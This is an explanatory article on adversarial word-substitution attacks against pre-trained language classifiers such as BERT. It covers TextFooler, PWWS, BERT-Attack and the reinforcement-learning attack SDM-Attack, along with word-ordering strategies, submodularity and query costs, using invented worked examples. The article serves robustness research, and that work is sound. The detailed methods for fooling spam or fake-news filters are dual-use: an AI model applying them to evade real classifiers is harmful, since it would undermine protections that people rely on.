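# Reinforcement-learning word-substitution attacks on pre-trained language classifiers, and why the order of attack matters

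## What is a word-substitution attack, and how is it scored?

A word-substitution attack makes a text classifier give a wrong answer by replacing a few words of its input with words of similar meaning. The altered text should still read naturally, and a person should still give it the original label. Most such attacks rank the words of a text once and replace them in that order. Since 2019, some researchers have instead treated the attack as a sequence of decisions, each of which takes account of the words already replaced. They use reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning by trial and error, to find good sequences.

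One example comes from MR, a dataset of single-sentence film reviews. The reviewer complains that Davis is "so enamored of her own creation" that she cannot see "how insufferable the character is", and a classifier correctly labels the sentence negative. In *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) ran their system, SDM-Attack, on this sentence. It changed only two of the 18 words, replacing "enamored" with "captivated" and "insufferable" with "indefensible", and the classifier's label changed to positive. The new sentence is still clearly negative, and the crowd workers who rated it gave it full marks for fluency, although "captivated of" is not idiomatic English.

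Researchers build such attacks mainly to measure how robust a classifier is and then to repair it. These classifiers sort reviews by sentiment, news by topic or e-mail into spam and not spam, or judge entailment, which is whether one sentence follows from another. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, pointed to spam filtering and fake-news detection as uses where an attacker has a motive to cause errors. High accuracy on ordinary test data does not mean a classifier is robust. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked two classifiers of IMDB film reviews with nearly equal accuracy, 89.2% for a small convolutional network and 90.9% for the much larger model BERT. Their attack, TextFooler, reduced the first to 0.0% and the second to 13.6%. On a fake-news dataset, they found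 it easy to make the classifier label real articles as fake and much harder to make it label fake articles as real. Developers can retrain a classifier with the attacked texts and their correct labels added to the training data, which Jin and colleagues found made it harder to attack.

### The victim model and its answers

The classifier under attack is called the victim model. In most work on learned attacks, it is a pre-trained language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of unlabelled text before being trained for a particular task. BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, learned largely by guessing words hidden from its input, a task called masked language modelling. The version that Jin and colleagues attacked has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Developers turn such a model into a classifier by adding an output layer with one score per label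 and then continuing the training on labelled examples, a stage called fine-tuning.

Given a text $x$ and a set of labels $Y$, the fine-tuned model computes a probability for each label and returns the likeliest one:

$$F(x) = \arg\max_{y \in Y} P(y \mid x)$$

The attacker looks for an altered text $x'$ such that $F(x') \neq F(x)$ and some measure of closeness between $x'$ and $x$ stays above a fixed threshold.

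A query is one call to the victim model with one text. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the model's parameters or training data and learns about the model only through queries. Each query returns the probability of every class in the soft-label setting, but only the final label in the hard-label setting. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a news classifier assigned a story about South Korea's uranium experiments to science and technology with 74% confidence. When "nuclear" was changed to "atomic", it assigned the story to world news with 87% confidence. If another synonym had only lowered the probability of science and technology from 74% to 60%, a soft-label attacker would know that the change had helped and could build on it, whereas a hard-label attacker would see the same label and learn almost nothing.

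SDM-Attack and TextFooler are soft-label attacks because they need the classifier's probabilities. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) consider the hard-label setting more realistic, because most commercial interfaces return no confidence scores. They also argue for keeping the number of queries low, because each call may cost money and many nearly identical texts can expose the attacker. The number of queries grows with the length of the text. Against BERT, TextFooler used 166 queries per text on MR, where reviews average 20 words, and 1,134 on IMDB, where they average 215.

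### Where the replacement words come from

A candidate is a word that the attack may put in place of a given word. The choice of candidates limits what the attack can achieve, since no order of attack can succeed if the candidates are useless. Carelessly chosen candidates also let the attack fool the classifier by changing the meaning of the text, which is not a real success.

Many attacks look for candidates among word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words as points in a space. Ordinary word vectors reflect the company that words keep, which is a problem here, because opposites keep much the same company. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, developed a correction. They define the distance between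 two words as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$d(u, w) = 1 - \cos(u, w)$$

Their method then moves the vectors to lower a loss with three terms. Each known pair of antonyms adds $\max(0,\, 1 - d)$, which pushes the two words apart until their vectors are at right angles. Each pair of synonyms adds $d$, which pulls them together. The third term increases when words that started as close neighbours move apart, which helps preserve the information already in the vectors. The roughly 12,800 antonym pairs and 31,800 synonym pairs came from existing dictionaries and paraphrase collections. After the correction, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

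TextFooler and SDM-Attack both take up to 50 candidates per word from these counter-fitted vectors, but TextFooler keeps only those with a cosine similarity above 0.7, while SDM-Attack accepts any above 0.5. A word's candidate list is the same in every sentence, so it doesn't distinguish between the word's senses. Jin and colleagues report an example in which "shows" was replaced with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows ransom money to another.

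WordNet, a large hand-built dictionary that groups English words by sense, is a second source of candidates. Ren and colleagues use all its synonyms for a word. For names of people, places and organisations, which have few synonyms, they add a name of the same type that occurs often in texts with other labels. The sentence stays grammatical, but the new name is not a true synonym and can change the facts of a news story.

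Masked language models supply candidates that depend on the sentence. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) feed the whole text into an ordinary BERT, without hiding the word they want to replace, and take the model's likeliest words at each position. In their example, "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well if "cat" were hidden. Leaving the words visible keeps the predictions closer to the original meaning and lets one pass through BERT produce candidates for every position. These candidates fit the grammar better than dictionary synonyms do, but BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, and in sentiment tasks an antonym reverses the correct label. Li and colleagues therefore use a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms for those tasks. BERT also splits rare words into pieces. The attack recombines candidate pieces into whole words, which can produce non-words. In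 tests by Fang and colleagues, it turned "enamored" into "enamoted".

### Constraints on the altered text

Attacks filter their candidates and their finished texts further. Fang and colleagues set out a typical list and applied most of it to SDM-Attack and its rivals alike:

- The attack must change fewer than 40% of the words.
- The new word must have the same part of speech as the old one. (They waived this rule for BERT-Attack.)
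- Stop words, very common words such as "the" or "when", must stay as they are.
- Candidates from word vectors must have a cosine above 0.5 with the original word.

These rules catch many bad substitutions, but not all. TextFooler once replaced "biking", which can be a noun or a verb, with "motorcycle" and left a sentence without a verb. Some attacks also check the whole sentence. TextFooler compares the altered sentence with the earlier one and drops candidates that lower the similarity too far. In one review, it changed "melrose place" to "melrose spot" with this check and to "melrose mise" without it.

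The limits differ a good deal between papers. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, allow changes to at most 10% of the words, require a sentence similarity of at least 0.9 and stop after 1,000 queries. The attack on the Davis review changed 11.1% of the words, so it would count as a failure under their rules. Success rates are therefore comparable only when they were measured under the same limits.

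### Four measures

Let $D$ be the set of test texts, $D_c$ the texts in it that the victim model classifies correctly before any attack, and $S$ the texts in $D_c$ for which the attack changes the label within its constraints. Chen and colleagues skip every text outside $D_c$, because there is no correct answer to overturn. The attack success rate is then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|S|}{|D_c|}$$

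Post-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the victim model still classifies correctly once the attack has done its work:

$$\text{post-attack accuracy} = \frac{|D_c| - |S|}{|D|}$$

Either number can be computed from the other if the accuracy before the attack is known, since post-attack accuracy equals original accuracy times one minus the success rate. For example, Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler lowered the accuracy of InferSent, an entailment classifier, from 84.3% to 3.5%. They report a success rate of 95.8%, which is $1 - 3.5/84.3$. Subtracting 3.5 from 100 would give 96.5%, so success rates from different papers are comparable only if they all use original accuracy as the denominator.

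The perturbation rate of one text is the share of its words that the attack changed. If the original text $x$ has $n$ words and the altered text $x'$ has a different word at $m$ of those positions, then

$$\text{Pert}(x, x') = \frac{m}{n}$$

Papers report the average over the successful attacks in $S$.

Semantic similarity is usually the cosine between two sentence embeddings, vectors that stand for whole texts:

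$$\text{Sim}(x, x') = \cos(\text{Enc}(x), \text{Enc}(x'))$$

Here $\text{Enc}$ is most often the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that Google researchers released in 2018. Identical texts score 1. The Davis review scores only 0.57, although a reader would find the two versions close, so the score should not be read as a percentage of meaning preserved. Jin and colleagues found that the measure is more stable for texts longer than about ten words, and they advise against judging short entailment sentences and longer reviews on the same scale. They also found that across their classification experiments, similarity fell almost linearly as the perturbation rate rose (r-squared of 0.94). The two measures therefore overlap heavily, at least for averages over whole datasets.

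An invented test set of five texts shows how the numbers come about. The attack must change fewer than 40% of the words.

| Text | Words | Correct before attack? | Outcome | Words changed | Perturbation rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | no | skipped | – | – | – |
| B | 20 | yes | success | 2 | 10% | 0.90 |
| C | 10 | yes | success | 3 | 30% | 0.70 |
| D | 25 | yes | success | 1 | 4% | 0.95 |
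| E | 20 | yes | failure | 7 | 35% | 0.55 |

The victim model classifies four of the five texts correctly at the start, so its original accuracy is 80%. The attack succeeds on three of those four, so the attack success rate is 75%. That rate excludes text A, which the model had already misclassified. Post-attack accuracy covers all five texts, and the model still classifies only E correctly, so it is 1/5, or 20%. The formula gives the same result, 80% × (1 − 0.75) = 20%.

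The average perturbation rate covers only B, C and D, so it is (10 + 30 + 4) / 3 = 14.7%. The average similarity covers the same three texts and is (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.85. Neither average includes text E, where the attack had changed seven words and an eighth would have reached the 40% limit. An attack that succeeds only on easy texts can therefore appear to alter texts less than it does.

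The perturbation rate can also be calculated in more than one way. Ren and colleagues describe theirs as the number of substitute words divided by the total number of words in the original texts. Pooling the three successes this way gives six changed words out of 55, or 10.9% instead of 14.7%, because the long text D counts for more than the short text C.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

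In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that makes decisions and learns from their consequences. Fang and colleagues frame the attack this way, with the victim model as the agent's environment. The state is the text after the replacements made so far. An action picks a word and replaces it with a candidate. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher for better steps. An episode is one run on one text, from the original wording to success or failure, and the attack path is the ordered list of substitutions in that run. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability or a value in a given state. For learned attacks it is a trained network or a table. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones discounted: $G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward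 at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. SDM-Attack uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so a reward of 1 for changing the label adds 0.81 to the return at the second step but 0.59 at the fifth. Other rewards being equal, a shorter attack path therefore has a higher return.

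## Why does it matter which word is replaced first?

The length of an attack path depends partly on which words the attack tries first. Most attacks use a static ranking of words, which they compute from the original text and never update.

### How a static ranking works

TextFooler is a simple example. In the pseudocode that Jin and colleagues published, it takes these steps:

1. Delete one word, query the victim model and record how far the probability of the true label falls. Put the word back and do the same for every other word.
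2. Sort the words by the size of this fall and remove the stop words.
3. Take the next word on the list. Try each of its candidates in the text as it now stands, drop those that lower the sentence similarity too far, and query the victim model with the rest.
4. If any candidate changes the label, keep the one that leaves the text closest in meaning to the original, and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the probability of the true label most, if any candidate lowers it, and return to step 3. If the list runs out, the attack has failed.

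Let $x_{-i}$ be the text without its $i$-th word and $y$ the true label. The score in step 1 is

$$I_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{-i})$$

If deleting the word is enough to change the label to some $y'$, TextFooler also adds the rise in the probability of $y'$ to the word's score, which moves the word further up the list.

Other attacks keep this plan but score the words differently. PWWS, the attack that Ren and colleagues designed, measures a word's saliency $S_i$, which is the fall in the true label's probability when an "unknown" token takes the word's place. It also tries every candidate for the word in the original text and records the largest fall, $\Delta P_i$. The score combines the two:

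$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i$$

PWWS includes the factor $\Delta P_i$ because a word can strongly affect the classifier's output yet have no synonym that lowers the probability of the correct class. This factor usually influences the order more than saliency does. A word with a saliency of 0.30 gets only 1.35 times the weight of a word with a saliency of zero, since $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$. PWWS computes both the order and the substitutes from the original text, then replaces the words one at a time.

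BERT-Attack replaces each word in turn with a mask symbol and measures how much the true label's logit falls. The logit is the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. To limit the number of changes, Li and colleagues keep only a fixed percentage of the words, those whose masking lowers the logit most. The attack lists candidate replacements using the original text, but chooses among them by testing them in the text as modified so far.

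For A2T, an attack meant to be cheap enough for use in training, Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, used gradients. The score of a word is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient of the model's loss $L$ with respect to the word's vector $e_i$:

$$I_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(x, y) \rVert_1$$

Gradient scoring rates all the words with one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas deletion needs a separate query for each word. When Yoo and Qi put gradient scores into TextFooler, the time to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews fell from 17,268 to 8,760 seconds. But a black-box attacker cannot compute gradients. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also notes that the size of a gradient, without its direction, does not precisely predict a substitution's effect.

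Researchers have continued to change how words are scored for replacement. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) starts with TextFooler's deletion scores, then fits a logistic regression to the attack's successful and unsuccessful queries and ranks words by the regression's coefficients. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) ranks words by how much they can raise the probability of one chosen label. It also fixes the order before the first substitution.

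Fang and colleagues object that the two-stage plan bases the order only on the original text, although each substitution can change how much the remaining words matter. They also object that the scores ignore meaning and fluency, which the attacks check only when they filter the substitutes.

### What depends on the order

The order of substitutions matters only because of how attacks proceed. A fixed set of substitutions gives the same text in any order. The two replacements in the Davis review, for example, produce the same sentence whichever comes first.

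An attack stops as soon as the label changes, so the order determines which words it has replaced by then. If the first three replacements don't help change the label, the final text contains three unnecessary changes. PWWS chooses every substitute in advance, so its order affects only when the attack stops and whether it changes the label within its limits.

In TextFooler and BERT-Attack, the order also affects which substitutes the attack picks, because it tests them in the current text. Suppose that word A has candidates $a_1$ and $a_2$, that word B has candidates $b_1$ and $b_2$, and that the label changes when the true label's probability falls below 0.50. The invented probabilities are:

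| | B unchanged | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A unchanged** | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| **$a_1$** | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| **$a_2$** | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

An attack that begins with A picks $a_1$, then $b_2$, and ends at 0.55 with the label unchanged. If it begins with B, it picks $b_1$, then $a_2$, and succeeds at 0.45. The words and candidates are the same, but the two orders lead to different texts. TextFooler's similarity check can also make the result depend on order, because it compares each new version with the current text, so a candidate may pass after one substitution and fail after another.

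An attack that needs many replacements can fail because it reaches its limit on changes or queries. In a seven-word text, two changes are 28.6% of the words and three are 42.9%, so an attack that must stay below 40% has to succeed by changing at most two words. Li and colleagues tested the effect of order on the entailment dataset MNLI. BERT-Attack reduced the victim model's accuracy to 7.9% when it replaced the most important words first, but only to 20.2% in random order and 27.2% with the least important words first.

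### Three words, two texts

In this invented example, two texts each have three replaceable words, A, B and C, with one candidate replacement per word. There are two classes, so the predicted label changes when the true label's probability falls below 0.50. The table shows that probability after each set of replacements. It differs between the texts only in columns AC and BC.

| | None | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
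|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text 1** | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| **Text 2** | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Alone, change A lowers the probability by 0.20, B by 0.15 and C by 0.08. A static ranking by these effects is therefore A, B, C. In Text 1 the probability falls to 0.70, then 0.62, then 0.40, and the attack needs all three changes.

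An attack that re-scores the remaining words after each step also begins with A. Replacing B next would lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.62, while replacing C would lower it to 0.45, so the attack replaces C and succeeds with two changes. C had the smallest effect of any word in the original text, but replacing A increases that effect from 0.08 to 0.25.

Re-scoring does not help in Text 2. The attack again replaces A first and then C, but this now lowers the probability only to 0.55, so it must replace B as well. Replacing just B and C would have lowered the probability to 0.45. No successful two-word attack starts with A, even though A has the largest immediate effect. To find the shorter attack, the method has to start with a word that has a smaller immediate effect so that the second replacement can bring the probability lower.

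Beam search is one way to look ahead. It tests every possible change, keeps the best $b$ texts instead of only the best one, and extends each of them in the next round (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). In Text 2, a beam of two keeps both A and B after the first round and finds BC in the second. But in a longer text, twenty other words might look better than B and C at the start, and a narrow beam would drop both. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses beam search because replacing words greedily in order of importance can cause unnecessary changes.

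*SSCAE* (2024) instead changes several words at once. It takes the $M$ highest-ranked words and tries combinations of their $N$ best substitutes, up to $N^M$ texts in all. This captures interactions between substitutes, but the initial ranking still determines which words it changes. With $M = 2$, it would change A and B in Text 2 and fail.

In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also object to scoring words separately. Their hard-label attack looks for a small set of words that keeps the label the same while the other words change. In the film review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" alone did not reliably preserve the label, but keeping both "great" and "character" did. Two words with independent effects could produce the same pattern, so the example does not prove an interaction. PivotAttack builds its set by adding the best single word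 at each step, so it can miss a good pair whose members look weak alone. Liang and colleagues note that beam search could find better sets but would use more queries.

Reinforcement learning is another option because it trains a policy on the return of the whole attack path. The policy could learn to replace B first in texts like Text 2 if similar first replacements led to short paths during training.

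### When is a simple order good enough?

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, treated the attack as choosing a set of words to change. Let $f(S)$ be the highest output for the target label (the wrong label, when there are two classes) that an attacker can reach by changing only words in the set $S$. The attacker wants the set of at most $m$ words with the highest $f(S)$. Lei and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the text.

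The problem is easy if the effects of the words simply add up:

$$f(S) = f(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the gain from the best substitute for word $i$. No set of $m$ words has a larger total gain than the $m$ words with the highest $w_i$. If some set of $m$ changes can flip the label, the top $m$ can too, so a static ranking by $w_i$ finds a shortest path. With two classes, the argument also works if the effects add up in the logits, because the attack only has to cross a threshold. But the ranking has to use $w_i$. Deletion scores measure the effect of removing a word, so they can put a word without useful synonyms at the top.

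Lei and colleagues show that the effects of word substitutions add up if we replace the classifier with a linear approximation, its first-order Taylor expansion around the original text. The gain from each substitution is then the change in the word's vector multiplied by the gradient. This approximation holds only near the original text, but even synonyms can have vectors that are far apart.

A weaker condition is submodularity, or diminishing returns. A function $f$ is submodular if a word adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it:

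$$f(X \cup \{i\}) - f(X) \;\geq\; f(Y \cup \{i\}) - f(Y) \quad \text{for } X \subseteq Y,\ i \notin Y$$

Text 1 violates this condition, because C adds 0.08 to the wrong label's probability on its own and 0.25 after A. When $f$ is submodular, a classical result that Lei and colleagues apply gives a guarantee for greedy choice, which adds the word with the largest gain at each step:

$$f(S_{\text{greedy}}) - f(\varnothing) \;\geq\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right)\left(\max_{|S| \leq m} f(S) - f(\varnothing)\right)$$

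The factor $1 - 1/e$ is about 0.63, so greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain with $m$ words. If the best $m$ changes would raise the wrong label's probability from 0.10 to 0.60, greedy choice is guaranteed to reach only 0.416, so the attack may still fail to change the label. The guarantee also requires re-scoring after every addition, so it does not cover static rankings. Under $f$, the attacker can choose all the substitutes again whenever the set grows, whereas TextFooler keeps its earlier substitutes.

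Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified classifiers. One is a convolutional network, which applies filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's highest response. The theorem assumes that:

- the network has no dropout or softmax layer, and its activation function never decreases;
- the windows do not overlap;
- the output weights are not negative;
- every substitute raises, or at least does not lower, the response of every filter.

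Under these conditions, a new substitute helps only to the extent that it produces a response above the highest so far, and that highest response rises as the attack changes more words. The proof handles windows of several words by treating each window as one unit, so it gives no guarantee for two changes within one window, where a filter might respond only after both words have changed.

The other classifier is a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and carries a hidden state forward. The theorem requires this state to be a single number, the weights on the state and the output to be positive, and the activation function to be non-decreasing and concave. Concavity means that the curve flattens as its input grows, so each further increase in the input has less effect.

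Real text classifiers don't meet these assumptions. Lei and colleagues attacked a recurrent network with 512 hidden units instead of one. BERT represents each word with a vector of 768 numbers, and its attention layers let every word affect the vectors of the others, so neither theorem applies to it.

The assumptions also rule out a common kind of interaction. If a negative review contains both "dull" and "tedious", either word may be enough for the classifier to label it negative. Replacing one then achieves little until the attack replaces the other, so returns increase instead of diminishing. The convolutional theorem excludes this case because its substitutions can only add evidence for the target label, never remove evidence for the true one. Yoo, Morris and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers, the model family that includes BERT, may still be approximately submodular. Their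 evidence is a comparison of search methods, and they leave the question to future work.

### What re-scoring costs

Re-scoring requires extra queries, which not every attack can make. For a text with $W$ words and $T$ candidates per word, Yoo, Morris and colleagues give the number of queries as proportional to $W \cdot T$ for a static ranking and to $W^2 \cdot T$ for a greedy search that tests every candidate of every word at each step.

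In this hypothetical example, a 200-word text has 50 candidates per word, and the attack succeeds after ten changes. The counts below exclude the single query for the original text and assume that no filter removes words or candidates.

| Method | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Delete each word once, then test candidates down the list | 200 + 10 × 50 | 700 |
| Repeat the deletions for all unchanged words before each change | (200 + 199 + … + 191) + 10 × 50 | 2,455 |
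| Score words as PWWS does, then insert the chosen substitutes | 200 + 200 × 50 + 10 | 10,210 |
| Test every candidate of every unchanged word before each change | (200 + 199 + … + 191) × 50 | 97,750 |

Full re-scoring takes about 140 times as many queries as deletion ranking. Repeating only the deletions takes far fewer, but deleting a word still does not measure the effect of its best substitute. Trying every combination is impossible, since there are $51^{200} - 1$ of them, a number with 342 digits. Even 700 queries can be too many, since Liang and colleagues tested attacks with a limit of 100 queries per text, which would cover only half of the deletions.

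In practice, filters remove many candidates, so the gap is smaller. With BERT as the victim and candidates from WordNet, Yoo, Morris and colleagues counted an average of 1,480 queries per successful attack for greedy search on Yelp reviews, against 238 for deletion ranking. On the shorter MR reviews, the averages were 69 and 40. On the short sentence pairs of the entailment dataset SNLI, with strictly filtered candidates from counter-fitted vectors, greedy search needed 7 queries and deletion ranking 22. Deletion ranking uses one query per word before it tests any substitute, and so few candidates remained that testing them all took fewer queries.

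An attacker with access to the model's parameters can re-score words with less computation. The attack by Lei and colleagues computes a new gradient in each round, takes the five words with the largest gradients and tests combinations of their substitutes. It keeps the combination with the strongest effect, which is not always the one with the fewest changes. In Text 2, it would test BC, which is enough to change the label, but would choose ABC because ABC's score of 0.40 is lower than BC's 0.45.

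Fang and colleagues consider re-scoring every word at each step to take too many queries for a black-box attacker. SDM-Attack instead uses a trained network as its word finder, the part of an attack that chooses which word to change next. The network reads the current text and scores its words without querying the victim model. In the 200-word example, only the 500 queries for testing candidates would remain. Training the network beforehand still takes many queries to the victim model.

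## How can an attack be written as a sequence of decisions?

A word finder can account for earlier substitutions only if it reads the altered text before each new one. Such a sequence of decisions is usually written as a Markov decision process. *The Silent Saboteur* (2025), a paper on attacking systems that look up documents and generate answers from them, defines this process as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma \rangle$. $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of possible states and actions. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the next state from the current state and the action, $\mathcal{R}$ gives the reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

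In a word-substitution attack, the state $x_t$ is the text after $t$ substitutions. An action is a pair $(i, c)$, where $i$ is the position of a word and $c$ is one of its candidate replacements. The transition deterministically puts $c$ in position $i$. The episode ends when the label changes, the attack reaches its step limit, or no word is left to change.

The table shows an invented attack on a seven-word review that the victim model correctly labels negative. The attack is not allowed to change the stop words "a" and "with", and in this example it always picks the word that the word finder gives the highest probability.

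| Step | Text before the step | Word finder's probabilities | Substitution | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a dull film with a weak ending | weak 0.45, dull 0.30, ending 0.20, film 0.05 | weak → feeble | negative |
| 2 | a dull film with a feeble ending | ending 0.65, dull 0.25, film 0.10 | ending → finale | positive |

After the first substitution, the word finder processes the changed text and gives "ending" a higher probability than "dull". A static ranking based on the probabilities at step 1 would have selected "dull" next.

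### How SDM-Attack chooses a word and its substitute

Fang and colleagues split each action into two decisions, which word to change and what to put in its place. One step of SDM-Attack works as follows:

1. A BERT encoder, which belongs to the attacker and is separate from the victim model, reads the current text and produces a vector for each word or piece of a word.
2. A binary vector marks the words that the attack may not choose, either because it has already changed them or because a rule forbids it.
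3. A linear layer turns each of BERT's vectors into a single score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. If the chosen item is only a piece of a word, the attack maps it back to the whole word.
5. The attack tries each of the word's candidates, of which there are at most 50, and keeps the one with the highest immediate reward.

Let $h_i$ be BERT's vector for item $i$ of the current text $x_t$. Let $m_i$ be 0 if the attack may not choose that item and 1 otherwise. With $w$ and $b$ as the weights and bias of the linear layer, the word finder's distribution can be written as

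$$\pi_\theta(i \mid x_t, m) = \frac{m_i \, e^{w^\top h_i + b}}{\sum_k m_k \, e^{w^\top h_k + b}}$$

The substitute then follows from a fixed rule. If $C_i$ is the candidate list of the chosen word and $r(x_t, i, c)$ the reward for putting $c$ in its place, the attack picks

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C_i} r(x_t, i, c)$$

The trained parameters $\theta$ all belong to the word finder. SDM-Attack chooses substitutes by testing them on the victim model at every step, much as TextFooler does, rather than by learning which ones work. The word finder's action is therefore only a position, and the choice of substitute is part of the environment's response.

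This division makes learning easier, but it limits what the attack can find. The word finder can choose a word with less immediate effect to help a later step, but the substitution rule cannot choose candidates this way. In the earlier example with two words and two candidates each, $a_2$ and $b_1$ together changed the label, and an attack that began with B found them. Suppose that $b_2$ alone had lowered the true label's probability to 0.70 instead of 0.78, and that the reward depended only on this probability. An attack that began with B would then pick $b_2$ over $b_1$, then pick $a_1$, and end at 0.55. An attack that began with A would also end at 0.55, so neither order would find the successful pair.

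*The Silent Saboteur* reverses these roles, using a heuristic to pick the next important word and a trained policy network to choose among its synonyms. The policy could learn to choose a weaker synonym now for a better result later, but it can't choose which word to replace next.

### How many attack paths are there?

Consider a text with 20 replaceable words and 50 candidates for each. The first action can be any of 20 × 50 = 1,000 substitutions and the second any of 19 × 50 = 950. The number of attack paths with exactly five steps is

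$$(20 \cdot 19 \cdot 18 \cdot 17 \cdot 16) \times 50^5 = 1{,}860{,}480 \times 312{,}500{,}000 \approx 5.8 \times 10^{14}$$

The same five substitutions produce the same text in any of their 5! = 120 orders, so there are only about $4.8 \times 10^{12}$ distinct final texts.

*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) defines the problem without order. For each word, the attacker selects one candidate or none, and tries to find the text that maximises an objective, such as one minus the probability of the true label, with as few queries as possible. This formulation is natural if only the final text matters. It does not represent a sequence of substitutions that ends early because the label has already changed, although a method that solves the problem must still test texts in some order.

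Once the word finder has chosen a word in a given text, SDM-Attack's substitution rule determines the substitute, so the search only covers which words to replace and in what order. This reduces the number of five-step paths from 580 trillion to 1,860,480.

Trying every path is still impractical. Many paths begin with the same steps, which need to be carried out only once, but an exhaustive search would take 1,984,000 steps if none of them changed the label early. At 50 queries per step, that is 99.2 million queries for one text. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, put the cost of a commercial sentiment classifier at about $0.20 per 100 queries and its response time at about one second. At those rates, the search would cost nearly $200,000 and take more than three years. Following a single five-step path takes 250 queries, and the word finder is trained to make that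 path a good one.

### Does the current text contain enough information?

A decision process is Markov if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. SDM-Attack relies on this assumption, which Fang and colleagues list as a limitation.

Part of the assumption holds. The victim model's output depends only on the text it receives, not on which word the attack changed first. The current text and the substitution also determine the next text. But the current text alone does not show which words the attack has already changed. A reader of "a dull film with a feeble ending" cannot tell whether "feeble" was in the original. The binary vector supplies most of this information, and the number of changed words determines how close the attack is to its limit on changes.

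The reward for semantic similarity is a bigger problem because it compares the altered text with the original, which isn't part of the state as Fang and colleagues define it. Suppose a second review read "a dull film with a frail ending" and the attack had replaced "frail" with "feeble". Both reviews would now have the same wording and the same word marked as changed. Replacing "ending" with "finale" would turn both into the same text, which might score 0.88 for similarity with the first original and 0.81 with the second. The same action in the same state would then get different rewards. The word finder cannot distinguish the two cases, so at best it can learn a preference that suits them on average.

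Adding the original text to the state would solve this, and the encoder could process both texts together. However, the input would be longer at every step, which matters for reviews of several hundred words.

The practical damage is probably small. Two originals rarely lead to exactly the same altered text, especially when the texts are long, and the victim's probabilities are unaffected. Some training methods also remain valid when the policy receives only part of the state. REINFORCE, which Zang and colleagues use, is one of them because it weights each choice by the rewards that actually followed it. But a policy that receives only part of the state may still get a lower return than one that receives all of it.

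### Left to right, or in any order?

A sequential attack can visit positions in a fixed order instead of choosing them freely. In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) trained an agent that goes through a sentence once from left to right. The agent attacked translation systems, aiming to make their output worse while keeping the meaning of the input.

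The state is a pair $(SRC, t)$, where $SRC$ is the current batch of source sentences and $t$ is the agent's current position. At each position, the agent's actor takes the sentence, the current token (a word or a piece of one) and its two neighbours as input, and decides whether to replace the current token. During training, the agent picks the replacement at random from tokens with nearby vectors. When it generates attacks after training, it always picks the one with the nearest vector. Its critic estimates the future reward, and the agent makes a change only if this estimate is positive.

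During training, a separate network called the discriminator checks whether each altered sentence still matches the original translation. If it rejects every sentence in the batch, the episode ends early with a penalty. The check depends on the original translation, which the state does not contain, so the state is incomplete in a similar way to SDM-Attack's.

A fixed direction makes each decision much simpler. For a 20-token sentence, the agent answers 20 yes-or-no questions, which gives $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible replacement patterns. Only 15,504 of these change exactly five tokens. The agent can still reach every set of positions, because each set has exactly one left-to-right order. In Text 2 of the earlier three-word example, replacing B and C was enough, so the agent would only need to skip A and replace the other two words.

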